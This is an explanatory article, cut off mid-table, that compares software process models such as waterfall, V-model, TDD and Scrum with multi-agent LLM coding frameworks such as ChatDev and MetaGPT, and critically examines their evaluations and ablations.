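# Role-based multi-agent software development frameworks and what they borrow from software process models

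## Software process models and language-model agents

A role-based multi-agent framework for software development is a program that builds other programs by running several copies of a large language model, each with a job from a human software team. A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text, much of it code, to continue whatever text it receives. One copy writes the requirements, another writes the design, and others write the code and the tests, with the framework passing the work between them in a set order. ChatDev and MetaGPT, both from 2023, and AgileCoder, from 2024, are among the best-known examples. Their designers took the jobs and the order from software process models, which engineers developed over decades to organize human projects. Whether this borrowing makes sense depends on what process models do for human teams.

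Researchers on agent frameworks often draw on four process models: waterfall, the V-model, test-driven development and Scrum. A small to-do application is enough to show how they differ. Its users add tasks, mark them as done, and view the list of open tasks.

### Waterfall and the V-model

The waterfall model divides a project into stages, each of which starts when the previous one ends. Most accounts trace it to Winston Royce's *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems* (1970), which shows seven steps: system requirements, software requirements, analysis, program design, coding, testing and operations.

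Suppose a team builds the to-do application this way. It first writes down the requirements, including that the list must appear within a second even when it holds 10,000 tasks. A designer then decides to store all tasks in one file, which the program rewrites at every change, and a programmer codes the design. A tester loads 10,000 tasks for the first time in the project, and the list takes four seconds to appear. No one-line fix will help, so the team must change either the storage design or the requirement.

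Royce saw this problem in the plain sequence, which he said "is risky and invites failure". Testing comes last, so developers can only analyze timing and storage on paper until then. A failure in testing can send the project back to its beginning, and Royce said it could overrun its schedule, cost or both by up to 100 percent.

Wheeler points out in *The Waterfall Model* that Royce never used the word "waterfall" and that many people who cite his paper have not read it. *Who's Afraid of The Big Bad Waterfall?*, a book chapter on the myths around the model, argues that quoting only Royce's warning is also misleading. This is fair, because Royce called the approach "fundamentally sound" and spent the rest of the paper on five additions to it. He wanted a preliminary program design before the analysis, extensive documentation, careful test planning, formal commitments from the customer along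 the way, and, if the product was new, for the team to do the job twice. In a 30-month project, the first 10 months might go to a pilot version. For the to-do application, a throwaway program with 10,000 fake tasks would expose the slow file in the first week.

Later writers mostly use "waterfall" to mean a single pass through development. *SOEN-101* (Lin, Kim and Chen, 2024), which compares process models for language-model agents, describes waterfall as a linear path in which each activity builds on the previous one, and does not include a pilot version or customer involvement in that definition.

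The V-model is a variant of waterfall that pairs every building activity with a checking activity. In *Software Life Cycle* (1998), a draft textbook chapter, unit tests check single pieces of code against the detailed design, integration tests check groups of components against the preliminary design, and further checks test the software against the requirements. In a diagram, the building activities run down one arm of a V and the checks run up the other. Ha, Kien and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Classical Software Process Models as Coordination Mechanisms for LLM-Based Software Generation*, stress that testers take part from the start, outlining the system tests while others define the requirements. So the tester of the to-do application plans the 10,000-task test in the same week as someone writes the 10,000-task requirement. This catches vague requirements early, since a tester can't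 measure "the list should be fast". It does not expose the slow file any sooner, because there is no program to run until the coding is finished.

### Test-driven development and Scrum

Test-driven development (TDD) works on a much smaller scale. Kent Beck set out its five steps in *Canon TDD* (2023). The programmer lists the behaviors to test, turns exactly one into a runnable test, changes the code until that test and all earlier ones pass, tidies the code if needed, and repeats with another item until the list is empty. For the to-do application, the list might begin with "a new task appears among the open ones", "a finished task disappears from them" and "a blank title gives an error".

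In test-driven development (TDD), Beck considers it a mistake to turn the whole test list into tests before writing any code, because making the first test pass may overturn a decision on which all the others depend. Having a tester agent write the full test suite up front, an obvious way to imitate TDD with agents, therefore doesn't meet his definition. TDD also has no roles, and a programmer can follow it alone. Beck calls it a programming workflow, though Lin and colleagues treat it as a process model alongside waterfall and Scrum.

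Scrum is one of the agile methods, which deliver software in small working pieces and expect the plan to change. Ken Schwaber and Jeff Sutherland first presented it in 1995, and their current definition is *The 2020 Scrum Guide*. Work proceeds in sprints of a month or less. A Product Owner keeps the product backlog, an ordered list of what the product still needs. At the start of each sprint, the Developers choose items from this list, which make up the sprint backlog together with a goal and a plan. The Developers meet for 15 minutes a day to adjust the plan. At the end of the sprint, the team shows the result to stakeholders (the sprint review) and then discusses its own way of working (the retrospective). A Scrum Master is accountable for the team's effectiveness and its use of Scrum. Work counts as finished only if it meets the Definition of Done, a written quality standard that might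 require all tests to pass and a second person to have read the code.

The first sprint of the to-do project might produce an app that can only add and list tasks. A customer tries it and asks for repeating tasks, which nobody had thought of, and the Product Owner puts them at the top of the backlog.

Scrum has only three roles, which are Product Owner, Scrum Master and Developers. It has no separate architect or tester, and Schwaber and Sutherland rule out sub-teams and hierarchies, on the principle that the members together have every skill the work requires. Lin and colleagues assemble a Scrum team from a requirement engineer, an architect, a developer, a tester and a Scrum Master, which puts a waterfall division of labor into a Scrum workflow. Schwaber and Sutherland write of partial versions that "the result is not Scrum". This need not matter to an engineer with a working program, but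 an experiment on "Scrum" with agents tests whichever parts of it the researchers picked.

### Five things a process supplies

Under the different names, a process gives a team some or all of the following.

1. Roles: who answers for which part of the work.
2. Stages: the order of the activities, and what must be finished before the next one may begin. Here the V-model follows waterfall closely. Scrum runs through all the activities again in every sprint.
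3. Documents handed over: written products of one activity on which the next one builds. Engineers call any such product, code and tests included, an artifact, and its passage from one role to the next a handoff. Royce held that until coding begins the documentation simply is the design. He would have wanted about 1,500 pages of specification for five million dollars' worth of software, against 30 pages for hardware at the same price.
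4. Feedback loops: the routes by which a late discovery changes earlier work. The loop lasts minutes in TDD and at most a month in Scrum. In a single-pass waterfall it can last the whole project.
5. Rules for changing shared code: who may change what, when, and which checks a change must pass before others rely on it.

Process models have few rules for controlling changes to shared work. Beck's rule that all previous tests must still pass is one, and the Definition of Done is another. In the systems-engineering version of the V-model, which Fairley, Forsberg and colleagues describe in *Vee Life Cycle Model*, teams "baseline" their plans and specifications, meaning that they fix an approved version and control later changes to it. None of these rules settles what happens when two programmers edit the same file on the same afternoon. Scrum is unlikely to settle it, since the 2020 edition of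 its guide dropped the remaining references to software work, such as testing, system and design, according to the Scrum Guides site's list of revisions. Human teams get the missing rules from configuration management, the tracking and control of changes to everything a project produces. *Software Life Cycle* treats it as a separate process that runs alongside all the stages, so a framework that copies only the stages and job titles omits it.

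### Agents, role instructions and context windows

In this field, an agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program sends the model text, runs any code or tool call in the reply, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until the task is finished. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering* (He, Treude and Lo, 2024) represents an agent as a tuple ⟨L, O, M, P, A, R⟩: the language model L, an objective O, a memory M, perception P (the inputs), actions A, and "rethink" R, a step that assesses the results before the next action. Under the paper's definition, a multi-agent system also has an orchestration platform, the software that controls how the agents interact and which information reaches them.

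A role is a job that the framework gives an agent through instructions in the model's input. The template of Lin and colleagues begins "You are a [role] responsible for [task]" and then gives the steps to follow and the material to work from, such as a requirements document. To turn the architect of the to-do project into its tester, the framework usually changes only these instructions, so both roles use the same model. In a review of 71 studies, He and colleagues list the common roles in code generation as orchestrator (which plans and delegates), programmer, reviewer, tester and information retriever.

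The context window is the maximum number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, that a model can take into account at once. Instructions, documents, earlier messages and code all share this space, and whatever does not fit has no influence on the reply. The GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI offered to programmers in early 2023 had a window of 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 English words. By 2024, developers could use models with windows of a million tokens.

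### Why people divide the work, and whether copies of a model should

Roles and stages cost money, and Royce conceded that customers would rather not pay for the extra steps and developers would rather not carry them out. Teams accept them anyway, partly because people have different skills. According to a volume from National Academies Press, analysis, design, coding, documentation and testing each require their own skills.

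Copies of one model do not differ in experience as human programmers and testers do. The instruction "you are a tester" adds no knowledge that the programmer's copy lacks. It may steer the model toward more useful answers, and Lin and colleagues cite earlier work to that effect, but a single agent could receive the same instructions one after another. The case for a separate tester is therefore much weaker than it is on a human team, unless the roles run on different models or have different tools.

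Limited attention is a better argument for dividing a project among agents. Nobody keeps the whole of a large system in mind, and the context window sets a comparable limit on an agent. Ha and colleagues list restricted working memory among the main obstacles to coordinating agents, along with the agents' partial view of the shared environment and communication overhead. Dividing a project gives each agent less text to work from. This was almost necessary when context windows held 4,096 tokens, but it is much less pressing with a million, at least for a to-do application, whose code would fit many times over.

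Dividing work among a team creates extra work in communication. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Frederick Brooks separates this into training, which grows in proportion to the number of workers, and coordination between pairs, which grows as n(n−1)/2 if every part of the task must be coordinated with every other. Three workers then need three times as much coordination as two, and ten workers form 45 pairs. Scrum limits the number of pairs by keeping teams to about ten people. Waterfall uses documents to reduce coordination, so a programmer can read the design without having to talk to everyone who shaped it.

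Agents hold no meetings and exchange messages in seconds, so part of this overhead disappears. But each message takes up room in the receiver's context window, and the receiver gets only what the sender wrote down. *Software Life Cycle* describes how project members supplement their formal documents with informal talk, especially during integration, when unforeseen problems come up. Agents can do this only if a framework gives them a way to.

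People also check each other's work better than their own. Royce wanted a second person to read every piece of code for slips such as dropped minus signs, and large projects often give quality control to a separate team because developers want to be finished. Agents get some of this benefit, since a reviewing agent with a fresh context does not see the programmer's reasoning. But the reviewer is a copy of the same model, so it may well misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way.

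The main difference is probably that human teams have to divide the work, because one person cannot build a large system in useful time, and so they accept the extra communication. A framework designer can choose between one agent and five, so using five needs a justification. Speed is the reason that transfers most directly from human teams, since five agents can work at the same time, though they may then be changing the same code.

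### Branches, merges and two kinds of conflict

Programmers handle simultaneous changes with version control, software that records every saved state of a project's files. Git is the most common tool. A branch is a separate line of changes that starts from a shared state, so that two people can work without disturbing each other, and a merge combines two branches. To merge, the tool compares each branch with the state from which both began. Where only one branch changed a passage, the tool takes that change. Where both changed the same lines in different ways, it stops and leaves the choice to a person. This is a textual conflict:

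```python
# shared starting point
def open_tasks(tasks):
    return [t for t in tasks if not t["done"]]

# branch 1 sorts by due date
    return sorted((t for t in tasks if not t["done"]), key=lambda t: t["due"])

# branch 2 hides archived tasks
    return [t for t in tasks if not t["done"] and not t["archived"]]
```

The right answer is to do both, and any programmer who sees the two versions can write it. Textual conflicts are a nuisance, but nobody overlooks them.

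A semantic conflict is worse. Both changes merge without complaint and then do not work together:

```python
# tasks.py, shared starting point: n is a position in the list
def complete(tasks, n):
    tasks[n]["done"] = True

# tasks.py on branch 1: n is now a permanent id, counted from 1
def complete(tasks, n):
    for t in tasks:
        if t["id"] == n:
            t["done"] = True

# menu.py, a new file on branch 2
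from tasks import complete

def complete_first(tasks):
    complete(tasks, 0)
```

The branches change different files, so Git merges them without reporting a conflict. In the merged program, `complete_first` looks for a task with the id 0, finds none, and does nothing, without an error message. Each branch passed its own tests before the merge, and both programmers did what they were assigned, but they interpreted `n` differently and neither had reason to notice. A test of `complete_first` would expose the fault if someone reran it on the merged code.

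### HumanEval, MBPP and pass@1

Most early papers on agent frameworks tested them on tasks much simpler than a project with branches. HumanEval, which OpenAI researchers released in 2021, consists of 164 Python problems. Each gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and tests check whether the model's completion is correct. MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), which Google researchers released the same year, has 974 short tasks of a similar kind. A problem in this style might ask a single programmer to write one function that takes a list of tasks and returns the unfinished ones in order of due date.

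The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems for which the first generated solution passes all the tests. If researchers draw n solutions to a problem and c of them pass, they estimate its pass@1 as c/n and average over the problems. Each HumanEval problem counts for 0.6 of a percentage point, so a two-point lead is about three problems and may be due to chance. Lin and colleagues therefore ran every experiment five times and reported the average and the spread.

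The score also depends on how thorough the tests are. Their best configuration without outside techniques scored 82.5 on MBPP but only 56.7 on MBPP-ET, a version with extended tests. Papers normally compare a framework's pass@1 with that of direct prompting, which means asking the same model for the function in one step, without roles or stages. Models of the GPT-3.5 generation left plenty of room to improve on that baseline. By 2024 the strongest models passed 90 percent of HumanEval with direct prompting, which leaves very little room for a team of agents to improve the score on problems of this size.

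## 2023: ChatDev and the waterfall model

### Role-playing pairs and a three-agent team

In early 2023, a person who wanted a chat model to finish a long task usually had to type one instruction after another. *CAMEL*, by Li, Hammoud and colleagues, replaced that person with a second copy of the model. One copy gives instructions and the other, the assistant, returns solutions. In the main example, a "stock trader" directs a "Python programmer" to build a trading bot. A human supplies only the idea and the two job titles. The prompts are written before the conversation starts, and the two copies then prompt each other. In some conversations, the assistant started giving instructions or promised work without delivering it, or the pair kept thanking each other. The prompts therefore contain rules such as "Never flip roles!", and the program limits every conversation to 40 messages. On 100 coding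 tasks, GPT-4 as judge preferred the pair's solution to a single GPT-3.5 answer 76 percent of the time. But GPT-4 had also condensed the pair's conversation into the solution it judged, so some of that margin may come from the stronger model.

*Self-collaboration Code Generation via ChatGPT* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) takes its order of work from waterfall. An analyst splits the requirement into subtasks and writes a plan, a coder writes the function, and a tester reports problems back to the coder, for at most four exchanges. All three share a "blackboard" that stores each stage's output. The tester doesn't run the code, but writes a report on a simulated test run. On HumanEval, this setup raised GPT-3.5's pass@1 from 57.3% to 74.4%, or 28 more problems out of 164. In a harder setting, where the model saw only the description of each function, the setup scored 63.5%, and adding a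 real compiler raised that only to 64.6%. For functions of a few lines, simulated testing seems to have worked nearly as well as running the code.

### The chat chain

ChatDev arranges pairs of agents like CAMEL's in a waterfall sequence to produce whole programs instead of single functions. Qian, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Communicative Agents for Software Development*, present it as a virtual software company. The user types a request about a sentence long, and agents in seven roles develop the program: chief executive, chief product officer, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer, tester and art designer. All seven are GPT-3.5 with different instructions.

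The 2023 paper describes four phases, the last of which is documentation. The final version, *ChatDev* (2024), evaluates the design, coding and testing phases, which have five subtasks in total. Design is a single subtask. Coding consists of writing the code and then completing it by filling in functions that the first draft left empty. Testing consists of code review, in which an agent reads the program, and system testing, in which the framework runs it.

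Each subtask is a chat between exactly two agents, an instructor and an assistant. In code review, for example, the reviewer instructs and the programmer assists. With two parties, the framework never has to work out who speaks next. In slightly simplified notation, the whole chain is:

```
chain      = ⟨P1, P2, P3⟩          the phases, in order
P          = ⟨T1, T2, …⟩           a phase is a series of subtasks
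T          = τ(chat(I, A))         a subtask yields the solution from one chat
chat(I, A) = ⟨I → A, A ⇝ I⟩↻       I instructs, A responds, and this repeats
```

The symbol τ stands for the step that extracts the solution from the conversation. The chat ends when the two agents agree and the assistant marks its answer as the solution. It also ends if two successive modifications leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds.

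Within a phase, both agents see the full conversation so far. The next phase receives only what τ extracted, so the programmer sees the executives' decisions but not the discussion behind them. This is a very short version of a waterfall handoff, and it saves room in the context window. Qian and colleagues ran the 2023 system on a version of GPT-3.5 with a 16,000-token window. They also removed old versions of the code from the conversation, so the agents saw only the latest one.

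The 2024 version adds what its authors call communicative dehallucination. A hallucination, in their use, is code that is incomplete, lacks something it depends on, or hides a bug. They blame many of these on vague instructions, which a model tends to follow at once by guessing whatever is missing. So the assistant first reverses the roles and asks for details, such as the exact name of a library and the class it needs from it, and writes its answer afterwards:

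```
chat(I, A) = ⟨I → A, ⟨A → I, I ⇝ A⟩↻, A ⇝ I⟩↻
```

The new part is the inner loop, in which the assistant asks questions and the instructor answers until the assistant has enough information to proceed. CAMEL had forbidden this because Li and colleagues found that questions from the assistant contributed to role flipping. ChatDev allows the flip for a limited purpose and then reverses it. The instructor is a copy of the same model, so it can add facts only if its own input contains them, for example in an error message. Otherwise, the question is mainly useful for making the model write out a detail before it writes the code.

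### One game through the chain

The 2023 paper includes extracts from the development of a Gomoku game, in which two players try to get five stones in a row on a 15-by-15 board.

The chief executive first asks what kind of product this should be, and the chat ends with the product officer's proposal, a desktop application. The technology officer then recommends Python with Pygame, a library for games, but the closing message of that chat contains only the word "Python". The programmer is told to write several Python files, with no graphics toolkit specified, and picks tkinter instead.

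A third design chat is meant to produce three ideas for making the game more imaginative. The product officer suggests board themes, player avatars and special moves, then starts talking about assigning a development team and setting milestones, as a manager in a real company might. The chat ends without the agreed closing message. In such cases, ChatDev gives the transcript to the model in a fresh chat and prompts it for the conclusion.

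In the coding phase, the programmer plans three classes, one each for the board, the course of the game and the screen. The art designer asks the programmer for a list of the pictures the game needs and has an image model draw them. The programmer then loads them into the interface. During code review, the reviewer points out that `check_winner` and `is_board_full` are still empty and explains how to write them. In the paper, the repaired `check_winner` tries to call itself to find out whether anyone has won. This cannot work, but the printed code is abridged, so the call may be shorthand.

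Then the framework runs the program, which stops with an error because its code never defines or imports `GomokuGame`. The tester explains the error message, the programmer adds an import, and the test passes. Finally, the agents write a user manual and a list of libraries to install. The list includes Pygame again, along with pandas, a package for data tables. It also includes tkinter, which is part of Python and not something Python's package installer can download, so the manual's installation command would probably fail.

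Much of this resembles a real project, including the library that went missing between design and coding. The system test was also useful because it exposed a crash at startup, and the interpreter's error message was specific enough to guide the fix. But nobody checked whether the finished game recognizes five in a row.

### The evaluation

Qian and colleagues first tried ChatDev on 70 tasks. The average program had 132 lines of code in about four files, took seven minutes to make, and cost 30 cents. They report that 86.66 percent of the programs ran without trouble. No whole number of programs out of 70 gives that percentage, so it probably comes from a smaller sample. Half of the failures came from the limit on the length of the model's output and half from missing or mismatched libraries. In the agents' conversations, 35 percent of the reviewer's comments were about functions left empty,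 and 46 percent of the errors in testing were modules that Python could not find.

The 2024 evaluation is larger. Its dataset has 1,200 short software descriptions in 40 categories, from education to games, and the model is again GPT-3.5. Since no tests exist for such open requests, the paper defines three measures of its own:

- Completeness is the share of programs with no placeholder code, such as a function that contains only a note to write it later.
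- Executability, in ChatDev's sense, is the share of programs that compile and run directly.
- Consistency is how closely the code matches the request. A neural network turns each of them into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two.

The overall quality score is the product of the scores for completeness, executability and consistency. ChatDev scored 0.56 × 0.88 × 0.80 ≈ 0.395, while GPT-Engineer, which uses a single agent to write the software, scored 0.142. ChatDev used about 23,000 tokens and 148 seconds per program, compared with 7,000 tokens and 16 seconds for GPT-Engineer. The paper also ranks ChatDev above MetaGPT, but MetaGPT's own paper reports the opposite order.

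None of the three measures requires the software to work correctly. A Gomoku game that opens a window, contains no empty functions and never declares a winner would get full marks for completeness and executability. It could still score well on consistency because its code would contain many words about boards and stones. The score is a reasonable test of whether a program is finished enough to try out, but it is weak evidence that users would get what they asked for, and it isn't comparable with pass@1.

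### What the ablations measured

The 2024 paper stopped the chain after each subtask and scored whatever code existed at that point.

| Chain stops after | Completeness | Executability | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code writing | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.251 |
| Code completion | 0.625 | 0.74 | 0.369 |
| Code review | 0.575 | 0.81 | 0.372 |
| System testing (full chain) | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.395 |

Consistency stays at about 0.80 throughout, so differences in the overall score come from the first two measures. The largest gain, from 0.251 to 0.369, comes from code completion, which looks for empty functions and fills them in. Filling them in is useful, but it is also what the completeness score counts. Review and testing together add only 0.026. They make more programs run but also leave more of them with placeholders, perhaps because the programmer shortens code while fixing something else.

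Deciding on a design before writing any code is the most waterfall-like thing ChatDev does, but the experiment doesn't show what this contributes because every row of the table includes the design phase. The paper doesn't test the subtasks in another order either.

Two further ablations kept the full chain but changed the agents. Without communicative dehallucination, quality was 0.309. Without the role descriptions in the agents' instructions, it fell to 0.221, lower than the full team's score after code writing alone. The paper presents this drop as strong evidence for the value of assigning roles.

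Based on the dialogues, the ChatDev paper attributes part of the loss from removing roles to phrases in the role descriptions. A programmer whose role includes "prefer GUI design" builds programs with windows and buttons, and without the phrase it uses plain text commands. A reviewer told to look carefully for bugs finds more of them, while one without a role gives general advice that leads to few changes. A single agent could also follow these instructions about what to build and check. The ablation removed them along with the job titles, so it doesn't separate their effects. The GUI phrase also explains only part of the result. Executability fell from 0.88 to 0.58 without the roles, and a text-only program should be no harder to run than one with a graphical interface.

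The experiment by Dong and colleagues comes closer to separating the effect of the steps from that of the role-playing. They kept the analysis, coding and testing steps and removed only the role-playing from the instructions. On the 160 HumanEval problems in this comparison, pass@1 was 60.0 without role-playing and 64.4 with it, a difference of seven problems. The coder on its own had scored 45.1 on the full set. So the steps account for most of the improvement, and telling the model it is an analyst or a tester adds a little, or possibly nothing, given how few problems are involved. Feedback helped most. One exchange between the roles raised the score from 45.1 to 60.4, and three more raised it to 63.5.

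ChatDev's result suggests that specific instructions and a second look at the code help, but it leaves open whether a company of agents is the best way to provide them.

### The authors' limits

The 2024 paper reports that agents tend to implement simple logic. A vague request for a Snake game produces a very basic one, and an information management system may be filled with fixed sample values instead of being connected to a database. The paper describes the technology as suitable for prototypes but not yet for complex real applications, and says future evaluations should cover functionality, robustness, safety and ease of use. It also notes that several agents need more tokens and time than one.

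The 2023 ChatDev paper warned that reviewers and testers struggle to find defects in large programs, and that results differ from run to run. It advised users to read the code before running it, because nothing in ChatDev checks the generated program for harmful file operations.

### What ChatDev took from waterfall

ChatDev took roles and stages more completely than the other three things a process supplies. It took the stages from the waterfall model and the roles from a company's organization chart, including a chief executive, a role that does not appear in Royce's paper.

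ChatDev's handoffs are much less detailed than the specifications Royce wanted. The programmer receives a few short design decisions, and the framework writes the manual after the code exists. A long specification would be excessive for a program of 132 lines, but the Gomoku game shows that a short summary can omit something the next agent needs.

Feedback runs mainly between the testing phase and the code. A reviewer or tester can have the programmer change a function, but a failed test can't reopen a particular design decision. The 2023 version handled this crudely: if a program still failed after the maximum number of tests, the framework developed it again from the start. The average program went through 1.4 rounds of development. Since a program takes only seven minutes, the return to the beginning that Royce feared hardly matters.

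ChatDev has almost no rules for changing shared code and little need for them, because only the programmer role changes the code, one chat at a time, while the other roles comment. The framework numbers each version and records it with Git, and there are no branches to merge. This avoids textual and semantic conflicts between agents, but it also means that two agents never write code at once.

Even people close to the project soon considered the fixed order of stages too rigid. *Think-on-Process* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which ChatDev's lead author co-wrote, let the model propose a sequence of phases for ChatDev to follow on each task. When a sequence led to a program that compiled, the system kept it as an example for later tasks. But the method treats any sequence with testing before coding as a model error. That would rule out test-driven development, so the generated processes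 could vary only within the waterfall order.

On January 7, 2026, the open-source group OpenBMB released *ChatDev 2.0*, also called DevAll, a platform on which users assemble teams of agents for any purpose without writing code. The release note, reproduced in NewReleases' *ChatDev 2.0 Release*, describes a move away from a "domain-specific virtual software company paradigm". The original code remains available on a separate branch, and the waterfall company is also available as a configuration file. An example in PyPI's *ChatDev Python SDK*, the project's Python package, runs a workflow named `ChatDev_v1.yaml`, and users can give its code review step a different model or new role instructions with a few lines of code.

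## 2023: MetaGPT and standard documents

### The telephone game

MetaGPT, which appeared in the same year as ChatDev, is an attempt to prevent information from getting lost, as the Pygame recommendation did in the Gomoku game. Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) compare a chain of talking agents to the telephone game, in which players whisper a sentence from one to the next until it is badly distorted. They also blame small talk between agents for some of the hallucinations in role-playing frameworks. In their invented example, a product manager named Alice asks an architect named Bob how he is, and Bob asks whether she has had lunch.

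MetaGPT's remedy is the standard operating procedure (SOP), a written routine that fixes who does what in an organization and what form each result must take. A software company might require all product managers to write their requirements under the same headings, so that the architects always know where to look. In MetaGPT, the procedures are part of the instructions to the model. Each role has a name, a goal, constraints, and a set format for the document it must produce. The agents exchange these documents instead of chatting. DeepWisdom, the company that started the project, expresses this in its *MetaGPT* documentation as "Code = SOP(Team)".

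A set document format guards against omissions better than a chat does. ChatDev's executive agents can end a design chat as soon as they agree on something, even if it is only the programming language. An architect agent with a set format also has to list the files and describe the interfaces. But the format doesn't make the entries correct, and a model can put plausible but wrong text under every heading.

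### Five roles and their documents

| Role | Works from | Delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Product manager | The user's request | Requirements document with goals, user stories, an analysis of competing products and a list of requirements |
| Architect | Requirements document | File list, data structures, interface definitions and a sequence diagram |
| Project manager | System design | Task list, with one task per code file |
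| Engineer | Tasks, design and requirements | Code |
| QA (quality assurance) engineer | Code | Unit tests |

A user story is a one-sentence request in the form "As a user, I want X, so that Y". A sequence diagram shows which parts of the program call which others, and in what order. An interface definition names the classes and functions and specifies what they accept and return. For the to-do application, it could specify that `complete` takes a task's permanent id rather than its position in the list, so two programmers who had both read it would not have disagreed about `n`.

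The roles also differ in their tools. The product manager can search the web, while the engineer can run code. This distinguishes the roles more than their job titles do, although one agent could have both tools.

MetaGPT writes extensive documents before it starts coding, as Royce recommended. Hong and colleagues ran a version without the feedback step on all 70 tasks of their SoftwareDev benchmark. The average project had 192 lines of code and three documents totaling 240 lines. It took under nine minutes and cost $1.12 to produce.

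### From a request to tests

The paper's appendix follows one project from the user's request to the finished program. Shortened, the documents look like this:

```
REQUEST (user)
  write a Python GUI app for drawing an image

In one MetaGPT example, the product manager's requirements document records the original requirement, a GUI color meter that outputs RGB values. It also includes a user story, in which the user selects any color on the screen and gets its RGB values, and a list of competitors such as Color Cop and ColorZilla.

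In one MetaGPT example, the architect writes a design document for a color picker. The design uses Tkinter for the window and Pillow to read the pixel under the mouse, and it lists four files: `main.py`, `color_picker.py`, `gui.py` and `tests.py`. In the field for anything unclear, the architect writes, "The requirement is clear to me."

CODE (engineer)
  color_picker.py: class ColorPicker
    select_color()  opens the standard color dialog, stores the choice
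    get_color()     returns the stored color

TESTS (QA engineer)
  a new picker is black; after the test sets white, it returns white
```

The middle of the chain works as intended. Based on the user story about colors on the screen, the architect chooses a library that can read pixels and specifies a file named `color_picker.py`, and the engineer then writes a file with that name. The architect's choice of Tkinter also reaches the engineer, unlike the choice of Pygame in ChatDev's game.

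The user asked for a drawing program, but the requirements document describes a color meter. The appendix ends with a picture of a finished "Drawing App", and the code has a button that opens a color dialog, which a drawing program needs but a meter for screen colors does not. The appendix therefore probably combines documents from two different runs. If they do come from a single run, the product manager lost the user's request at the first handoff, and the architect had no reason to notice. The "Original Requirements" field should preserve the request, but the model fills in that field too. It would be safer for the framework to copy the user's words into it unchanged.

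The tests are also weak. In the printed test file, the line that imports `ColorPicker` is only a comment, so the tests would stop with an error. If they ran, they would show that the object can store and return a color, but they would not press the button.

### The message pool

MetaGPT's agents post their documents to a message pool that every agent can read, instead of sending them to one another directly. Five agents form ten pairs, and with the pool the framework doesn't need to arrange an exchange for each pair that has something to share.

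If every agent read everything, the pool would fill their context windows with irrelevant text. So each role subscribes to the kinds of document it needs. The architect follows the product manager's requirements and can mostly ignore documents from the QA engineer. An agent starts work only when all the inputs it depends on have arrived. In simplified form:

```
when an agent posts a document to the pool:
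    for each role that subscribes to this kind of document:
        add the document to that role's inputs
        if the role now has every input it needs:
            run the role and post its result to the pool
```

For the to-do application, the architect would start when the requirements document was ready, and the project manager would start when the design was ready. The engineer would wait for the requirements, the design and the task list. No agent has to tell the others when to start, because the order follows from what each role needs.

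The shared message pool probably does more than the document formats to reduce the distortion that builds up in the telephone game, where each player hears only the one before. MetaGPT's engineer can read the requirements directly as well as the architect's version of them, whereas ChatDev's programmer gets only what the framework extracted from the previous phase. The model has to read more as a result. In the run on all 70 tasks, it took in about 26,600 tokens per project and wrote about 6,200.

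Hong and colleagues removed roles in one ablation and executable feedback in another, but never the pool or the subscriptions, so their results don't show how much either contributes. The pool also delivers documents without controlling who may change them, which becomes a problem once several agents edit the same code.

### Executable feedback

Early versions of MetaGPT had an agent review the code without running it. The reviews overlooked some errors, which Hong and colleagues put down to hallucination. They therefore added what they call executable feedback:

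1. The engineer writes code from the requirements and the design.
2. It writes unit tests for that code and runs them.
3. If a test fails, it compares the error with the requirements, the design and the existing code files, all of which it keeps in memory.
4. It corrects the code and tests again, until the tests pass or it has retried three times.

The documents matter in the third step because an error message shows where the program stopped, but often not what it should have done there. Suppose the to-do application crashes because `menu.py` calls `finish_task` but `tasks.py` contains only `complete`. Either name could be the mistake, and the interface definition shows which one is wrong.

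The engineer writes both the code and the tests, so if it misreads a requirement, the same mistake will probably appear in both and the tests will pass. The loop also changes only the code. If the architect has decided to store all tasks in one file and the list takes four seconds to appear, the engineer gets three more attempts but can't change how the tasks are stored.

### HumanEval and MBPP

With GPT-4, MetaGPT scored 85.9% pass@1 on HumanEval and 87.7% on a 427-task version of MBPP, which Hong and colleagues reported as the best results at the time. Executable feedback accounts for 4.2 points on HumanEval (about seven problems) and 5.4 points on MBPP (about 23 problems).

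In their slides for a 2024 conference, Hong and colleagues put the improvement over GPT-4 on HumanEval at 28.2 percent. This compares MetaGPT with the 67% that OpenAI had published for GPT-4. But the appendix of the paper also contains the results of their own direct prompting of GPT-4, averaged over five runs, and these are much higher:

| Setup on HumanEval | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, OpenAI's published figure | 67.0 |
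| GPT-4, problem text only | 72.4 |
| GPT-4, problem text only, with the code extracted from the reply | 81.2 |
| GPT-4, with an instruction to answer only in Python | 80.0 |
| MetaGPT without executable feedback | 81.7 |
| MetaGPT | 85.9 |

Extracting the code properly from GPT-4's replies added almost nine points, twice as much as executable feedback did. MetaGPT's relative improvement over GPT-4's 81.2 is about 6 percent. Without feedback, its lead is half a point, or less than one problem, assuming the versions of GPT-4 were similar. So on HumanEval, nearly all of MetaGPT's advantage seems to come from running the code, and little or none from the five roles and their documents.

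This is unsurprising because a problem that requires only a single function leaves the product manager and architect little to decide. Larger tasks are needed to test whether their documents are useful.

### The project tests

The tasks in SoftwareDev, MetaGPT's benchmark, are requests such as "Create a snake game". Human raters score each program's executability from 1 to 4, where 1 means it doesn't work, 2 means it runs, 3 means it mostly does what the rater expects, and 4 means it is flawless. This score is closer to what a user cares about than ChatDev's executability measure, which counts any program that compiles and runs.

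Hong and colleagues compared frameworks on seven of the 70 tasks: five small games, an Excel viewer and a program for managing customer records. MetaGPT scored 3.75 and ChatDev scored 2.25. Without executable feedback, MetaGPT scored 3.67, so feedback hardly changed the rating. It did reduce the corrections that people had to make by hand, each up to three lines long, from 2.25 to 0.83 per project. Typical corrections were for missing imports and wrong class names, which show up as soon as someone runs the program. Feedback increased MetaGPT's token use by 27 percent.

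The paper describes the seven tasks as randomly selected, but they may have been a little easier than the rest. Without feedback, MetaGPT averaged 3.36 on all 70 tasks and 3.67 on these seven.

To test the roles, Hong and colleagues started with the engineer alone and added the others:

| Agents | Cost | Lines of code | Corrections by hand | Executability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | $0.92 | 83 | 10 | 1.0 |
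| Engineer, product manager | $1.06 | 112 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
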